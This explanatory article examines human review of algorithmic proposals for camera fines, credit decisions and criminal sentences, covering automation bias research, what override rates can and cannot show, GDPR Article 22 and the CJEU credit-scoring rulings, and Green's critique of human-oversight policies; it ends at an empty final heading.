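# Human review of algorithmic decisions on fines, consumer credit and criminal sentences

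## How machine proposals reach the person who decides

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a computer system suggests an outcome and a person accepts or changes it before it takes effect. Public authorities use this process to issue traffic fines, lenders use it to grant or refuse credit, and criminal courts, especially in the United States, use it when judges sentence offenders or release defendants before trial. The proposal is the score, risk category or suggested decision that the system gives. The reviewer is the official, lender's employee or judge who can accept or change the proposal. An override is a final decision that differs from the proposal.

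The law usually relies on human reviewers to reject wrong proposals, but researchers disagree about whether reviewers can do this. Some of the disagreement is about human psychology, but much of it is about which cases reach a person and what that person can see and change. Fines, loans and sentences differ on both points.

### From camera image to fine

In Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph drivers to catch phone use and unfastened seatbelts. Image-recognition software examines the pictures first and deletes those in which it finds no possible offence, so no official ever sees them, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Flagged images go to an employee of the private company that owns the system, who sees them cropped to hide irrelevant details and the occupants' identities, and can reject them or pass them on. Two officials at the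 state's revenue office then examine the remaining images and decide whether to issue a fine.

According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024. The company's staff reviewed 2.7 million of them, the revenue office reviewed 137,000 possible offences, and 114,000 fines went out. The company's staff rejected roughly 95% of the flags they reviewed, and the officials rejected roughly 17% of the cases the company sent them. The first percentage is approximate because the software may assess the same photo and vehicle more than once. That rate is high partly by design. The auditors describe the software as a filter and say that the large number of company reviews lets people check more of its output while its accuracy improves.

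The Queensland Revenue Office's *About fines in Queensland* states that a driver who receives a notice has 28 days from the date of issue to pay it, transfer it to someone else or dispute it in court. The office will also review a camera fine if the driver sends in evidence. A mistake against the driver leads to a fine only if one company employee and two officials all miss it, and the driver can still contest it. Nobody can correct a mistake in the driver's favour once the software has deleted the image.

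Other Australian states use a similar sequence, but different people carry out the last step. In Victoria, independent officers verify the flagged images and the police decide on the fine, according to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*. In South Australia, a human adjudicator checks each detection, a trained police officer checks it again, and the notice goes to the vehicle's registered owner, according to Think Road Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

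### From loan application to credit decision

Lenders can also divide the work by score. Suppose a lender scores applications from 0 to 100 and, to use invented numbers, its software approves everyone above 70, declines everyone below 40 and refers the rest to staff. An applicant who scores 72 gets the loan without anyone reading the file. If the score is 55, an employee sees it together with the application, and perhaps some payslips, and can approve or decline the loan. The employee cannot change the score, which comes from a formula that the lender or an outside company maintains.

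A third applicant scores 38 because his credit record contains a namesake's unpaid debt. The software declines him without human review, so he has to find the mistake himself and complain. Unreviewed errors can therefore harm the person the decision concerns, which is the reverse of the camera case. The lender can also expand or reduce human review without changing its staff. If it raises the lower cut-off from 40 to 50, applicants who score between those numbers are no longer reviewed.

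In some banks every application reaches a person, at least on paper. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for the innovation laboratory of the French data protection authority, describes the practice behind a December 2023 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The German company SCHUFA supplied banks with a score estimating a customer's creditworthiness, and a bank employee was supposed to verify the score and then apply or reject it. According to Barot, the employees never contested the score, which matters for what the law accepts as a human decision. However, Barot is summarising a lawsuit and gives no count of loan files, and the summary does not show whether the employees checked the scores and agreed with them or did not check them.

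### From risk score to sentence

In criminal sentencing, a judge always makes the decision. Someone, typically a probation officer, enters facts about the defendant into a risk assessment instrument, a statistical tool that scores how likely the defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The score goes into the file the judge reads before sentencing. The judge cannot change the score but does not have to follow it, and a higher court may change the sentence on appeal.

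*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, compares the information available to the instrument and to the judge. The instrument makes a forecast from recorded facts, X (age, charges, earlier convictions). The judge has X and also U, information that no form records, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also exposed to noise, ε, which covers the judge's own fatigue and the defendant's demeanour. The machine's forecast is f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε). On this account, a judge can legitimately depart from the score because of something important in U but not because of ε, though the two departures may look identical from outside.

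A camera system proposes a fine that an official either issues or does not, but a risk score of "high" does not specify a sentence. Judges also weigh deterrence and retribution, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, so a judge who gives a high-risk defendant a short sentence may still fully accept the forecast. To count overrides in sentencing, a researcher must first decide which sentence would count as following the score.

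The label "high" also depends on a threshold. The instrument produces a probability, say 35%, and its designers or the court system must decide whether that counts as high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative rather than empirical, since a lower threshold marks more harmless people as dangerous and a higher one misses more of those who will reoffend. A judge who sees only the label cannot tell how close the probability was to the threshold.

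The Queensland camera software uses machine learning, but most risk tools in courts do not appear to, so the phrase "artificial intelligence" can mislead. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. Its designers seem to have estimated the weights with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and then rounded the resulting odds ratios to whole numbers. In an invented example, if an earlier failure to appear multiplied the odds of another by 2.1, it would earn two points, and if a pending charge multiplied them by 1.3, it would earn one. Adding the points only approximates the regression, which multiplies the odds ratios.

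COMPAS, a commercial instrument that comes up in most public arguments about the subject, has limited documentation, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a linear regression. The Level of Service Inventory, which courts and probation services use in many countries, dates from the 1990s and grew out of clinical psychology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working system in this field that used advanced machine learning, at the parole board in Pennsylvania. Traditional credit scorecards also work by adding points.

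A simple tool is easier to check than a complicated one if its maker publishes the weights, but it still makes many mistakes. A common measure of how well a tool ranks people is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, covered nine instruments used in sentencing. In studies with more than 500 people, it found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75, so judges who use these instruments will regularly receive wrong scores.

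### Automation bias

A reviewer may see the proposal, have the evidence against it and have the power to change it, and still let the error through. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, as when an official signs off a fine for a driver holding a wallet. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something the system did not flag, as when a loan officer overlooks a forged payslip because the score raised no alarm.

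Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment, which comes from aviation research, in 1999. Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates sat at a simplified flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Each participant met 100 events. The aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

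Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Aided participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (about 65%), although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and one participant followed none.

Overall, the aided group did better, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and, by subtraction, about six fewer on the other 12. So a system can improve decisions in general while making people worse at catching its errors, and catching those errors is the reviewer's purpose under the law.

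The participants underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, but their caution evidently did not protect them from error. Within the aided group, though, those who felt that the aid made them more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for the task, made more errors of both kinds.

These were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake, and professionals might behave differently. But Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use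 of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency, the related failure to monitor a machine while busy with other tasks, affects experts as well as beginners and does not go away with simple practice.

Adding a second person may not help much either. Skitka ran a follow-up with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. This result applies only loosely to arrangements like Queensland's, where two officials examine each case, because the second student in each pair had to solve arithmetic problems at the same time, while a revenue official has a single photograph to judge.

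The experiment counted errors but did not establish whether participants had failed to look at the gauge or had looked and believed the aid anyway. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) use this difference to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as deference, in which the operator treats the machine as a higher authority than the evidence.

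An official shows the weak form by approving a fine without enlarging the photograph, and the strong form by enlarging it, seeing a wallet, and still approving the fine because the software identified a phone. More time to look might correct the weak form but would do little for the strong one. Which form is more common probably depends on the task. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in Skitka's research, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when all the evidence was easy to see, while attention and effort mattered more when the evidence was harder to access.

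Both forms of automation bias require that contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. A bank employee who receives only a score cannot show automation bias in this sense, however many wrong scores he applies, because he has nothing to check them against. The fault then lies with whoever decided what information he would receive.

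### Algorithm aversion and anchoring

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. Barot describes 2015 forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts instead, although the human forecasts had an error rate up to twice as high. Algorithm aversion leads reviewers to change correct proposals, whereas automation bias leads them to accept wrong ones. The same office can have both problems, and a reviewer can move from automation bias to algorithm aversion after a system's first obvious failure.

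Anchoring occurs when a number seen first pulls a later estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Unlike automation bias, it does not require the number to come from a machine. If a judge who would have reached 24 months unaided reads "36 months" before opening the file and settles on 33, she has technically overridden the proposal. The figure has still pulled her towards it, and it might have done so just as well if a prosecutor had written it.

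A 2021 medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarised by Barot, shows why deference to machines is hard to separate from the effect of seeing advice early. Doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human, although humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when the label said "algorithm". Yet their diagnoses were still better when the advice was better and worse when it was worse, whichever label it carried. Barot suggests that the advice may have influenced them because they saw it before forming a view, not because they deferred to machines. If so, hiding the proposal until the reviewer has formed a first opinion would reduce its influence more than warnings about computers would.

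### Why an override rate does not measure review

In substantive review, the reviewer has the information, time, authority and incentive to change a proposal, and changes wrong proposals more often than right ones. Nominal review exists on paper but hardly affects which wrong proposals take effect. It can also do harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology magazine article, gives the example of patients who trust a computer's diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even though the approval did not make it more accurate.

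The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change, is often the only figure an authority has for telling the two apart. A rate of zero is a bad sign if some of the proposals are wrong, but an authority can learn very little from any other rate, as a small calculation shows.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. Each decision has only two possible outcomes, so changing a wrong proposal corrects it and changing a right one creates an error.

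| | Wrong proposals changed | Right proposals changed | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Reviewer A | 50 | 10 | 6% | 60 |
| Reviewer B | 50 | 150 | 20% | 200 |
| Reviewer C | 6 | 54 | 6% | 148 |

Reviewer B leaves twice as many errors as there would be with no reviewer, although B overrides more than three times as often as Reviewer A and so might look more independent. Reviewer C has the same override rate as A but picks the 60 proposals at random. Since nine in ten proposals are right, nine in ten of C's changes introduce errors.

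Two other rates are needed. One is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer changes: 50% for both A and B, 6% for C. The other is the share of right proposals that the reviewer changes: 1.1% for A, 16.7% for B and 6% for C. Call the first h, the second f, and the share of proposals that are wrong p. Review reduces the number of errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f.

If 10% of proposals are wrong (p) and the reviewer corrects half of them (h), review reduces errors only if the reviewer mistakenly changes less than about 5.6% of the right proposals (f). This limit falls as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong and the reviewer corrected five, mistakenly changing six of the 990 right ones would make review worse than no review.

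The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose all 1,000 proposals are to fine a driver. Reviewer B then spares 50 innocent drivers but lets off 150 guilty ones. Anyone who thinks a wrongful fine is more than three times as bad as a missed one should prefer B to no reviewer. They should still prefer A to B, since A spares as many innocent drivers and lets off only ten guilty ones.

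Ordinary statistics, such as the Queensland figures, do not supply these rates. The company's staff dropped about 95% of flags and the officials dropped about 17% of the rest, but the published counts do not include how many of the dropped cases were real offences or how many of the 114,000 fines were mistaken. For camera fines, an auditor could estimate both numbers by re-examining a sample of the photographs, if the authority had kept them. This is harder for lenders and courts, because an applicant who was refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it, and a defendant in prison has little opportunity to show whether he would have reoffended.

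## Why the law asks for a human decision, and what counts as one

Human review can add more errors than it corrects, so accuracy alone doesn't justify a legal requirement for a human decision unless there are grounds for expecting a good reviewer. Supporters of the requirement offer such grounds, as well as reasons other than accuracy. European Union data protection law reflects several of their reasons, and the cases that have tested the law's limits concern consumer credit.

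### The case for a human decision-maker

A credit score describes how a group behaves. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), which concerned the credit agency SCHUFA, scoring assumes that a person assigned to a group with comparable characteristics will behave as the others did. If a borrower misses three payments while she is in hospital, her score falls as anyone's would. A loan officer who reads her letter explaining why can consider whether those payments still matter to her ability to repay now that she is back at work.

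Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes individual justice as the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this value. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that the growing use of predictive algorithms in judicial decisions is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. She writes that these algorithms draw their authority from patterns in whole populations, while the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

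Binns's argument would hold even if the data had no gaps. A lender could add a field for hospital stays, and the borrower's score would then reflect how other former patients had repaid. That score might be more accurate, but it would still rest on what other people did. By contrast, the simpler argument that a judge knows things no form records, such as a defendant's remorse, gets weaker as systems record more.

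One objection is that people generalise too. The loan officer who trusts the borrower's recovery probably does so because he has seen others recover, and a judge who gives weight to remorse has some view of how remorseful defendants tend to behave. If so, the human decision is only less explicit about its comparisons, which hardly makes it more just. A defender of individual justice could answer that a person can drop a generalisation on hearing why it does not fit, whereas a formula applies the same weights to everyone. People do seem able to do this, but the argument supports human review only if the reviewer reads the letter and is free to act on it. Human decisions can also be less consistent, since two loan officers may treat the same hospital stay differently.

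The argument is stronger in some fields than in others. A camera fine usually depends on one question of fact, whether the driver was holding a phone, and personal circumstances matter only in unusual cases, such as a driver calling an ambulance. A sentencing judge has to decide what a particular person deserves for a particular act, and a forecast based on similar people can help with only part of that decision.

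Supporters also want somebody to answer for the outcome. A person who decides can give reasons, and a superior or a court can hold her to them. When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, each can say the other is responsible. SCHUFA told the woman who brought the case that its business customers made the decisions. But a customer that relied on the score would generally not have known how SCHUFA had calculated it, so putting an employee's name on the refusal would not have given the woman someone who could explain the score.

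The last reason is dignity. Someone facing prison or the loss of a home loan may want to explain her side to a person who can understand it and might be persuaded. Supporters value this even when the result stays the same, as people value a hearing they go on to lose. But the listener needs the power to change the decision, because explaining oneself to an official without it may feel worse than filling in a form.

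If reviewers generally added more mistakes than they removed, that would seriously weaken the argument from unrecorded facts. It would weaken the argument from dignity less, because someone could reasonably prefer a person who listens but makes mistakes to an accurate formula. But a reviewer who approves every score without opening the file serves none of these purposes.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

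The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition, which a company can breach even if nobody complains.

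The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee at least the same rights. Even under an exception, the decision may not use sensitive data such as health records without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A lender that wanted to add a field for hospital stays to an automated system would therefore normally need each applicant's explicit consent.

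Human involvement can come before the decision or after it. If a lender's employee takes a real part in the decision, it is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, the lender needs an exception and must involve a person afterwards if the applicant asks. In the invented lending example, a person is involved before the decision on the applicant who scored 55, while the applicant who scored 38 has to ask for one afterwards.

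Article 22 does not define "solely" or specify how much time the human must spend, what she must see or whether she must be able to change the result. Under Recital 71, companies should use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors, but the recital includes no similar standard for the person who intervenes. A company could comply with the wording by appointing someone who catches almost no errors, which is partly why critics charge that such rules give false assurance.

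Companies also have an incentive to claim that a person decided. If a decision is automated, the company must tell the applicant so and provide meaningful information about the logic involved. If an employee's signature were enough to take a refusal outside Article 22, a lender could easily avoid those duties.

### When a score is itself the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection commissioner for the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

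The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring. The lender might have that duty but could not fulfil it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU answered yes on 7 December 2023. It applied three conditions from the wording of Article 22:

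- There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically from personal data, so the agency's own step met this condition.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", which the judges considered enough.

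The judges also considered the purpose of Article 22. If the law treated the score as mere preparation, companies could avoid the article by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the decision. Under the ruling, SCHUFA's scoring was lawful only if it fell under one of the article's exceptions. The Wiesbaden court then had to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided one. It had serious doubts, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

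In Barot's account of the case, bank employees were supposed to verify the score and never contested it. The judgment does not mention bank employees. The judges relied on how often a low score led to a refusal and did not examine what anyone at a bank had read or considered. So the ruling does not settle whether an employee who approves every score counts as a human decision-maker. The judges avoided that question by ruling that the score was itself a decision, made earlier and without human involvement.

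The test therefore measures something close to an override rate and has the same weakness. A court that counted only outcomes could not tell careful reviewers from arbitrary ones, so a lender could escape the rule by reversing some refusals arbitrarily. However, the CJEU set no percentage, and a later court could look at how a lender's staff work as well as how often they agree with the score.

The ruling also divides the powers a reviewer needs between the agency and the bank. If the score is the decision, the applicant's right to human intervention applies to the agency that produced it. The agency's employee can correct the score, but only the bank's employee can grant the loan, generally without being able to see how the agency reached the score. An applicant whose record includes a debt owed by someone with the same name might have to persuade the agency to correct the score and then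 return to the bank.

Lawyers and regulators differ on how far the reasoning extends. The German law firm HÄRTING stressed that Advocate General Priit Pikamäe's advisory opinion, given before the ruling, concerned a narrow set of facts in which companies, by established practice, base their decisions decisively on the score. The Hamburg data protection commissioner took a wider view on the day of the judgment. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023), the commissioner compared credit agencies to artificial intelligence systems, which organisations also often use to prepare decisions.

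The judges worried about evasion specifically in cases involving an applicant, a lender and an outside agency. A lender that calculates its own scores knows the formula and can explain it, so the gap that troubled the Wiesbaden court does not arise in the same way. Article 22 plainly applies if such a lender's computer refuses the loan automatically, but the ruling leaves it less clear whether the article applies when an employee sees the score and nearly always agrees with it.

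### The right to an explanation

A second credit case dealt with what a person needs to know to contest an automated decision. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her credit standing, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The customer, known as CK, asked how the company had assessed her. It replied that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it sent, which included a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna city authority refused to enforce the ruling, although the company had disclosed nothing further. CK went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert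 to establish what information the company had to give her.

The expert's long list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

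The CJEU took a different approach in February 2025, holding that people subject to automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this duty, because most people could not follow them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result.

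An explanation of that kind could help the applicant with the namesake's debt. Suppose the lender tells him that an unpaid debt lowered his score from 58 to 38. He knows that he has no such debt and can prove it. The full formula would give him more information, but he would have to find the false entry and work out its effect himself. The CJEU linked the two rights because people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand why it went against them.

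The explanation must also be true. The CJEU held that if the company told CK her credit was good but told the telephone operator it was bad, it had to explain the difference. If the company claims that the details CK needs to check the explanation are trade secrets, it must show them to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

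However, the right belongs to the applicant, not to the employee who reviews the decision. A bank clerk who receives a score from an agency has no equivalent right to know what lowered it. If the applicant obtains an explanation and shares it, the clerk may have the evidence she needs to depart from the score, but otherwise she has only the number. The system therefore relies heavily on applicants asking questions after a refusal.

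The right to an explanation is also strongest where no human made the decision. The CJEU based its ruling on automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, and the GDPR guarantees information about the logic involved "at least in those cases". If a lender's employee makes a genuine decision, the lender may have to explain less about the score she used. That is defensible if she can give the applicant her own reasons, but it works badly if the score is her only reason.

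### Proposals to change the European rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would amend Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The main dispute is over the exception for contracts, which requires automation to be "necessary".

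An online lender that promises an answer within a minute could hire staff to read applications, but they would need a day. On a strict view, automation is convenient for this lender but not necessary, because a person could make the same decision. The proposal would permit automation even where a person could decide, if the article's other conditions were met. Business supporters regard this as a useful clarification. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that if necessity depends on how a company designs its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it. This is a real problem, since almost any lender could promise an answer faster than a person can give one. But the strict view would leave the exception covering very little, because a person could in principle make nearly any decision that a computer makes.

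The change has not become law, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the revision of Article 22. The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) summarises the Council's GDPR amendments without mentioning Article 22, although a short summary could omit a change. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not adopted a position when the Council approved its own and was discussing the package in November 2026.

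Other parts of the package could make decisions harder to contest even if Article 22 stays the same. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims. In one case, six Uber drivers had used their right of access to ask how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld drivers' claims against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, and ordered both to disclose data and information about certain automated systems.

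Under the amendments, the study found, a company could resist such a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute and was not exercising data protection rights. A borrower seeking information about a credit score to sue a lender might get the same answer. The amendments are not yet law, so this is a prediction, and courts might reject the argument. But the explanation that CK won is useful mainly to people who want to dispute a decision, so barring requests made for that purpose could remove much of its value.

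The EU has already postponed the duties that a separate law, the AI Act, places on high-risk systems, including duties on human oversight. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on new application dates on 7 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and from 2 August 2028 for others.

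## Two objections to relying on human review

Some critics say human review is a formality that mainly protects the system from criticism, and they would put tighter limits on the tools. Others would put tighter limits on the reviewers, who they say depart from good advice too often and too unevenly.

### What oversight policies ask of people

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned disputed American risk tools, either in criminal justice or in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Green sorted the documents by their central demand:

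- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen insist that a person keep discretion. The organisation behind the Public Safety Assessment, for example, stresses that judges do not have to follow it.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input, as a Washington State law does for important government decisions that involve facial recognition.

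Green's first finding is that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little in a criminal court, where a judge decides anyway, and elsewhere it may be satisfied by someone approving the algorithm's output without examining it. A right to request human review after a decision helps only people who know about it and can wait for the answer.

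Discretion lets reviewers change a decision, but Green reads the research as showing that they mostly use it badly, whether they accept the algorithm's output or override it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk tools, but typically to detain people whom the tool would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

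None of the seven policies on "meaningful" input defines the word, but Green draws three conditions from them. The reviewer must have the authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and consider all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority to disagree. Understanding is harder to achieve. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust even in wrong recommendations, and another in which a more transparent model left people less able to detect its errors. Considering all the relevant information is also hard, because training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

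Green also thinks the reviewer's job makes little sense. An authority adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge the tool's predictions, which is harder than making their own.

That argument is convincing for forecasts, because usually nothing in a defendant's file shows that a risk score is wrong. It is less convincing for errors of fact. An official can see that a driver is holding a wallet without being better than the software at sorting millions of photographs, and a loan officer can notice that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name without being good at predicting who will default.

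### How review can protect a faulty tool

Second, Green finds that these policies make faulty tools look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and the score came with a list of warnings. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

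Green sees a contradiction here, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that is not allowed to change any. The court worried about the tool's errors and about due process, and Green thinks judicial discretion solved neither problem.

Human review also lets an authority defend a tool in two incompatible ways. Austria's public employment service praises its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when criticized, it calls the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a person must check.

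The evidence for this second finding is weaker than for the first. Green shows that agencies, vendors and courts defend their tools by pointing to the human reviewer, but not that they would have given up the tools without one. *Loomis* comes closest to showing this, because the court made discretion a condition of using the score.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash and protects the driver.

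One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and started the accident.

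Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Two of the three pilots had also spent most of their careers in planes where pilots monitor more than they fly.

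Elish argues that people receive blame out of proportion to their control, though she does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, perhaps because the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is.

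Mistaken fines and loan refusals rarely make the news, so public blame may matter less for the people who review them. But people in public administration do get blamed for a system's errors. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the people who had used it. So did the police chief, who called the investigation sloppy, although he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

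### Green's alternative

Green wants the authority to justify a tool in two stages before using it. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

In the first stage, the authority writes a report explaining why the tool is suitable. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the tool was, including, in Green's view, police facial recognition. For other uses, the right division of work between people and the tool depends on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how well the tool has performed in open and rigorous tests.

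| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool decides | Mainly or only people decide, using the tool where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy tool | Mainly or only people decide, using the tool where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Camera fines would probably fall in the top left if the software had passed such tests. Sentencing belongs on the right, however good the instrument is.

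If people will work with the tool, the report must also contain evidence that they can oversee it. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who will use the tool, followed by monitoring once it is in use. Until the authority provides this evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight does not work. A fines office, for example, would need the two rates that ordinary override statistics leave out.

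In the second stage, the authority publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the City Council's approval since 2018 to use surveillance technology. National agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, as American agencies do when they make regulations.

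### What weak review can still do

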